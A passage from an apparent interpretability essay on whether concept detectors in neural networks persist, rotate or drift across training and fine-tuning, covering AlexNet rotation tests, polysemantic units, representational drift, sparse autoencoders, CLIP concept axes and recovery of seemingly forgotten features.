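$$A' = 0.6A + 0.8B, \qquad B' = -0.8A + 0.6B$$

| Image | A, earlier | B, earlier | A′, later | B′, later | 0.6A′ − 0.8B′ |
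|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 6 | −8 | 10 |
| Car | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Waterfall | −10 | 0 | −6 | 8 | −10 |
| Sky | 0 | −10 | −8 | −6 | 0 |

A's label changes from "dog" to "car", and B's changes from "car" to "waterfall". The last column, a weighted sum of the two later activations, matches A's old activations exactly, and 0.8A′ + 0.6B′ gives B's. Later layers could therefore classify every image as before after a small adjustment to their weights. A record of top labels would instead suggest that the network had lost its dog detector and gained one for waterfalls.

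A weighted sum like this is called a linear readout. In a real network nobody knows the weights in advance, so a researcher runs the same images through both checkpoints and finds the weighted sum of units in the later checkpoint that best predicts the unit in the earlier one. If that sum also predicts well on new images, the information is still in the layer, though the network may no longer use it.

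### The rotation test in AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues found that the units of a layer in AlexNet include more unique concept detectors than random mixtures of those units do, which is a reason to follow units over random mixtures. Some earlier researchers had thought the choice was arbitrary, because the mixtures seemed as easy to interpret. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 dimensions of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, which turned each unit into a mixture of all 256, and dissected the mixtures as if they were units. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations removed fewer detectors, and full rotations also lowered the count in AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet.

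The rotation hardly affected classification. Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365 and retrained the layers above them from new random weights. Accuracy was 51.7% when they rotated the convolutional output first and 51.9% when they didn't. A network can therefore classify about as well when concepts don't line up with its units, but ordinary training lines many of them up anyway. One likely reason is that AlexNet sets negative activations to zero separately for each unit, so which directions are units affects training.

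The test also limits how far the two-unit example can apply to AlexNet. In the second half of the baseline run, the number of concepts with a detector fell only from 64 to 61. A random rotation of the whole layer would have left about 13, though small groups of units could still have rotated among themselves.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that activity rotates more easily during training in networks with batch normalisation. Most of the later tracking studies use ResNets, which have batch normalisation, so rotation could explain more of their label changes.

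AlexNet's units are much better than random directions, but well-chosen directions might be better still. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the units of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. The components accounted for the network's function more fully and were easier for people to understand.

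### Polysemantic units and the dispute of late 2026

The main objection to following units has been that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) argued that units are not the natural parts into which to divide a network, citing a well-known unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more features than units stores several unrelated features in each unit. If that is right, a unit's top label can leave out much of what the unit responds to. The InceptionV1 unit, for example, could lose its response to cats while its label stayed "car".

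In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped find the original example, argued that researchers had misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If he is right, this affects tracking too, because Broden has no label for such a shape. Dissection could call the unit "cat" at one checkpoint and "car" at the next even though it detected the same shape at both.

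Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no units that were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single unit covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while separate units covered specific kinds in the larger ones. This resembles splitting, but the comparison is between networks of different sizes, not one network at different times.

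Cammarata also followed units during training and found that they tend to expand to related concepts. One unit in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the last stage might call the unit polysemantic, but its history makes the connection clear. If such expansion is common, it is a reason to follow units through training instead of giving up on them.

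Most of the numbers come from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of unit "poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay informal, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a unit adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. In the sampled cases, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answer to both is "John", the word the unit promotes. Units in image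 networks may also look polysemantic from their inputs but have a single effect on the output. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect would miss this because they label units only by the inputs that activate them.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the unit activations examined on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of units were 95% accurate in distinguishing passages where a unit responded from random text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues concede that some units are polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP units as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

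inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many units per token as the smallest. Even if every unit is easy to describe, an account of one prediction may involve a very large number of them. Others doubt the broader claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work.

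For image networks, the argument that units are clean still depends heavily on Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1. Nobody has shown that the units of the AlexNets and ResNets in the tracking studies are equally clean. Even a perfectly clean unit can stop detecting its concept while another unit starts detecting it.

### Representational drift

Neuroscientists have seen this happen in animals, where the cells that respond to a familiar place or smell change over days and weeks although the animal behaves as before. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift as a change in how a network represents a task that accumulates instead of reversing and doesn't affect performance on that task. By this definition, most of the change in a network trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Places is learning and forgetting.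 It would count as drift only if the network could still classify ImageNet as well as before.

The most detailed measurement in an artificial network comes from *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, November 2026), which examined 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens. For each of 169 pieces of Python, such as the keyword "for", Wilam ranked the model's 147,456 MLP units by how much more strongly they responded to it when it was used in its grammatical role than when it wasn't. The top 5%, or 7,373 units, counted as its carriers. At the same checkpoint, two versions of the test prompts gave sets of carriers that overlapped by 84%, so Wilam treated the remaining 16% as noise.

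For 16 of the 169 constructs, Python's grammar largely determines a nearby token, so Wilam used the model's loss on that token to measure behaviour. This loss stopped improving early, within the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. The carriers never settled for any of the 169 constructs. Near the end of training, the share of carriers that left a set within 20,000 to 30,000 steps was still about 30 percentage points above the noise, down from 40 points at 84 billion tokens. Wilam tested whether the method could detect settling by inserting artificial settling points into the data. The method found over 99% of the abrupt ones but missed gradual ones late in training.

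The model relied on whichever units were carriers at the time. Removing a construct's current carriers hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size, by a median of 0.06 nats at the first checkpoint, 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. Wilam also took the units that were carriers at 84 billion tokens and removed them at the end, when only 14% of them were still carriers. This hurt performance by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, a difference too small to distinguish the two. Tracking the units identified as important early on would therefore have meant tracking mostly the wrong ones later. A linear readout of the whole population still identified the constructs with a median accuracy above 99.7% at all three checkpoints where Wilam tested it.

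Units often returned to a set after leaving it, rather than being steadily replaced by new ones. Of the units that left, 57% came back at some later checkpoint, compared with 17% of similar units that were outside the set at the time. Wilam describes a lasting pool of units that can carry a construct, with a changing subset carrying it at any moment.

AlexNet's detectors seem far more stable, since 94% of them kept their top label in the second half of the baseline run. But the two measures differ, because a top label depends on how concepts rank within one unit, while a carrier set depends on how units rank for one concept. A dog detector could drop from the layer's best to its tenth best and still have "dog" as its top label. The learning rate may also matter. It was constant in the main OpenCoder run, and turnover slowed for all 169 constructs in a branch where it decayed. The training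 data changed at the same time, so Wilam couldn't tell which change was responsible.

Evidence of drift in image networks comes from August 2026. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained ResNet-18s on a sequence of classification tasks drawn from ImageNet. After each task, they ran the same set of unseen images from the first task through the network and compared the activations with earlier ones. They tried four ways of training:

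| Training rule | Earlier tasks | New tasks | Activations on first-task images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on each task in turn | mostly forgotten | learned | changed as the task was forgotten |
| Replay, which mixes in stored images from old tasks | remembered best | learned | drifted steadily |
| Learning without Forgetting, which preserves old outputs | partly remembered | learned | drifted at an intermediate rate |
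| Elastic weight consolidation, which holds important weights in place | protected by near-frozen weights | learned poorly | hardly changed |

Drift was clearest in the networks trained with replay, where accuracy on the first task stayed high while the activations became less similar to the original ones with every further task. Later layers changed faster than early ones. The similarities between images were much more stable than the activations of particular units, as one would expect from something like a rotation. Si and Qin give few figures for these networks in their text, but they report some for a recurrent network that learned 18 cognitive tasks with replay. Its accuracy on old tasks was almost always at least 95%, but the correlation between its earlier and later activity patterns on the first task's trials fell to 0.59 by the end.

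Si and Qin then added a penalty to replay that held the first task's activations in place. The stronger the penalty, the less the network drifted and the worse it learned new tasks. They caution that the penalty may interfere with learning for other reasons, so drift isn't necessarily useful in itself. The networks also learned and forgot different amounts under the four rules, which makes the rules hard to compare directly. Nobody labelled the units, so we can't tell whether a dog detector in these networks became weaker, switched to another concept or was replaced by another unit.

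### Tracking features with a sparse autoencoder

If concepts can move between units, a researcher can try to follow the feature instead, usually with a sparse autoencoder. It computes feature activations $z$ from a layer's activations $h$, then rebuilds the layer from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction across the units, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping few features active. With several checkpoints, the researcher has to choose what to hold constant, and each choice misses something different.

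| Method | What stays constant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fit one autoencoder and apply it to every checkpoint | the dictionary | It misses new features, and old ones seem to vanish if their directions move |
| Fit a new autoencoder at each checkpoint and match the features | nothing | Refitting changes the dictionary even if the network stays the same |
| Fit one crosscoder to all the checkpoints | each feature's activation on an input | It may leave out short-lived features |
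| Average the activations for labelled images | the list of concepts | It misses any concept not on the list |

A crosscoder uses one list of features for all the checkpoints, but gives each feature a separate direction for reconstructing each checkpoint's activations. If a feature's direction has almost no length at the first checkpoint and grows longer from there, the network acquired the feature during training. The direction can also rotate between checkpoints and still count as the same feature, which solves the problem in the two-unit example. However, a crosscoder may miss short-lived features, because its dictionary is limited and a feature that exists at only one of 20 checkpoints improves the reconstruction of only that one.

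Autoencoders also find features in untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that several methods, including sparse autoencoders and readouts, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Some of the features an autoencoder finds at an early checkpoint may therefore come from the images rather than from training. To study when features appear, researchers need to run the same analysis on the untrained network and subtract what they find there.

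### Concept directions in CLIP

A researcher can avoid the dictionary altogether by starting from labelled images. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, used 1,000 visual concepts, each with 100 pictures in which people had marked the concept. For $m$ pictures with activation vectors $x_i$, they scaled each vector to length 1, averaged the results and scaled the average $\bar{r}$ to length 1 as well:

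$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i \rVert}, \qquad a = \frac{\bar{r}}{\lVert \bar{r} \rVert}$$

They called $a$ the concept's axis. The drift between two checkpoints is 1 minus the inner product of the concept's axes at those checkpoints, so it is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if the new axis is perpendicular to the old one.

Tang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch and compared later checkpoints with epoch 10 rather than the untrained network, because a network with random weights has no meaningful axes. By the final checkpoint, the axes had turned in all five blocks they examined. In the last block, the axes for the plotted concepts had drifted by a cosine distance of roughly 0.65 to 0.87, or about 70 to 83 degrees. Sampling error is much smaller. In a published CLIP model, axes from two separate sets of 100 pictures of the same concept differed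 by only 0.003 on average.

This large drift doesn't show that the network's concepts changed, because a rotation of the whole space would have turned every axis too. The activations of any 100 photographs may also share a large component, and if that component turned, all the axes would turn with it. Two results fit this possibility. Total drift over the five blocks ranged only from 2.36 to 2.92 across the concepts. And on a balanced test of the published model, only 55% of the pictures inside the region that Tang and colleagues fitted around a concept showed that concept, where chance is 50%.

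They also found that pictures of the same concept moved closer together. In the last block, the largest distance from a picture to its concept's axis, on the same scale as the drift, fell from about 0.60 to 0.28. A rotation can't cause this, because it leaves the angles between vectors unchanged. But the distances would also shrink if the network's activations for all photographs became more similar. To measure how much of the drift is specific to individual concepts, one could subtract the average activation of all images and then align the two checkpoints with the best-fitting rotation.

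Drift on the same measure is much smaller during fine-tuning. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, with reinforcement learning, drift reached only about 0.026 in the last layer they examined and stayed close to zero in earlier ones. This agrees with the finding that light adaptation of CLIP mostly linked existing features to new classes.

### Lost and hidden concepts

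Filus and colleagues come closest to showing what happens to a concept that a network seems to have forgotten. They trained ResNet-18s on small sets of classes in turn, using either two sets of five from CIFAR-10 or two or ten sets of 20 from Tiny ImageNet. After each set, they fitted a sparse autoencoder to the network's activations on that set's images, then applied the same autoencoder, unchanged, after the network had learned later sets.

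A feature counted as active if it exceeded its original average on at least 5% of the task's training images. If it fell below that standard after further training, they called it seemingly deleted. They then fitted a linear map from the later network's activations $h_{t+s}$ to the earlier network's activations $h_t$ on the same images:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert W h_{t+s}(x) + b - h_t(x) \bigr\rVert^2$$

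This does for a whole layer what the weighted sum did for unit A. Filus and colleagues counted features as recovered if they became active again after the mapping. For the rest, they trained a classifier to predict from the later activations where each feature had originally been active. They called a feature decodable if the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above zero, and lost if it was zero.

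With Learning without Forgetting on the two-task version of Tiny ImageNet, the mapping reduced the share of features that seemed deleted almost to zero. Recovery was less complete with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on the first five classes dropped from 93.3% to 66.9% and the mapping restored most but not all of the information about those classes. Recovery also tended to get harder as the number of later tasks grew.

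The finding that nothing was lost is weaker than it sounds, because an F1 score above zero is very easy to get. If a feature is active in 10% of the images, a classifier that guesses "yes" at random half the time scores about 0.17. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that very low scores may mean almost no recoverability. The standard for deletion, in contrast, can overstate loss. Because the threshold stays at the feature's original average, a feature that responds to the same images at half its old strength could count as deleted. Network Dissection avoids this problem by recomputing its thresholds.

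Preserving accuracy did not necessarily preserve features. A method that combines replay with preserving old outputs kept first-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 85.6%, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training. Yet its seemingly deleted features were not consistently easier to recover than those of ordinary training, and under both methods they became harder to decode as the network learned more tasks. This matches the drift that Si and Qin saw under replay, which trains the network to keep giving the right answers on stored images but does not require it to compute them in the same way.

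In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each unit of several fine-tuned language models with the same unit before fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning reused what units already did, and that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. In this case, comparing units one by one was enough to expose hidden information.

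Units are therefore still worth following, as long as a unit's loss of a label isn't taken to mean that the layer has lost the concept. Researchers could check whether the concept remains for each of the 117 units that changed label between ImageNet and Places by fitting a linear readout that predicts the unit's old activations from the fine-tuned conv5. For unit 15, a good prediction would mean that the layer still separates white dogs from other things, although the unit itself now detects waterfalls.

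The readout would need a control, because almost any well-trained layer contains some information about dogs. The researcher could fit the same readout to an AlexNet trained only on Places. If that network predicted unit 15's old activations equally well, the result would be little evidence of what fine-tuning had preserved. If the fine-tuned network predicted them clearly better, part of the dog detector would have survived in other units, and the researcher could test whether the network still used it by removing the readout's direction from conv5.
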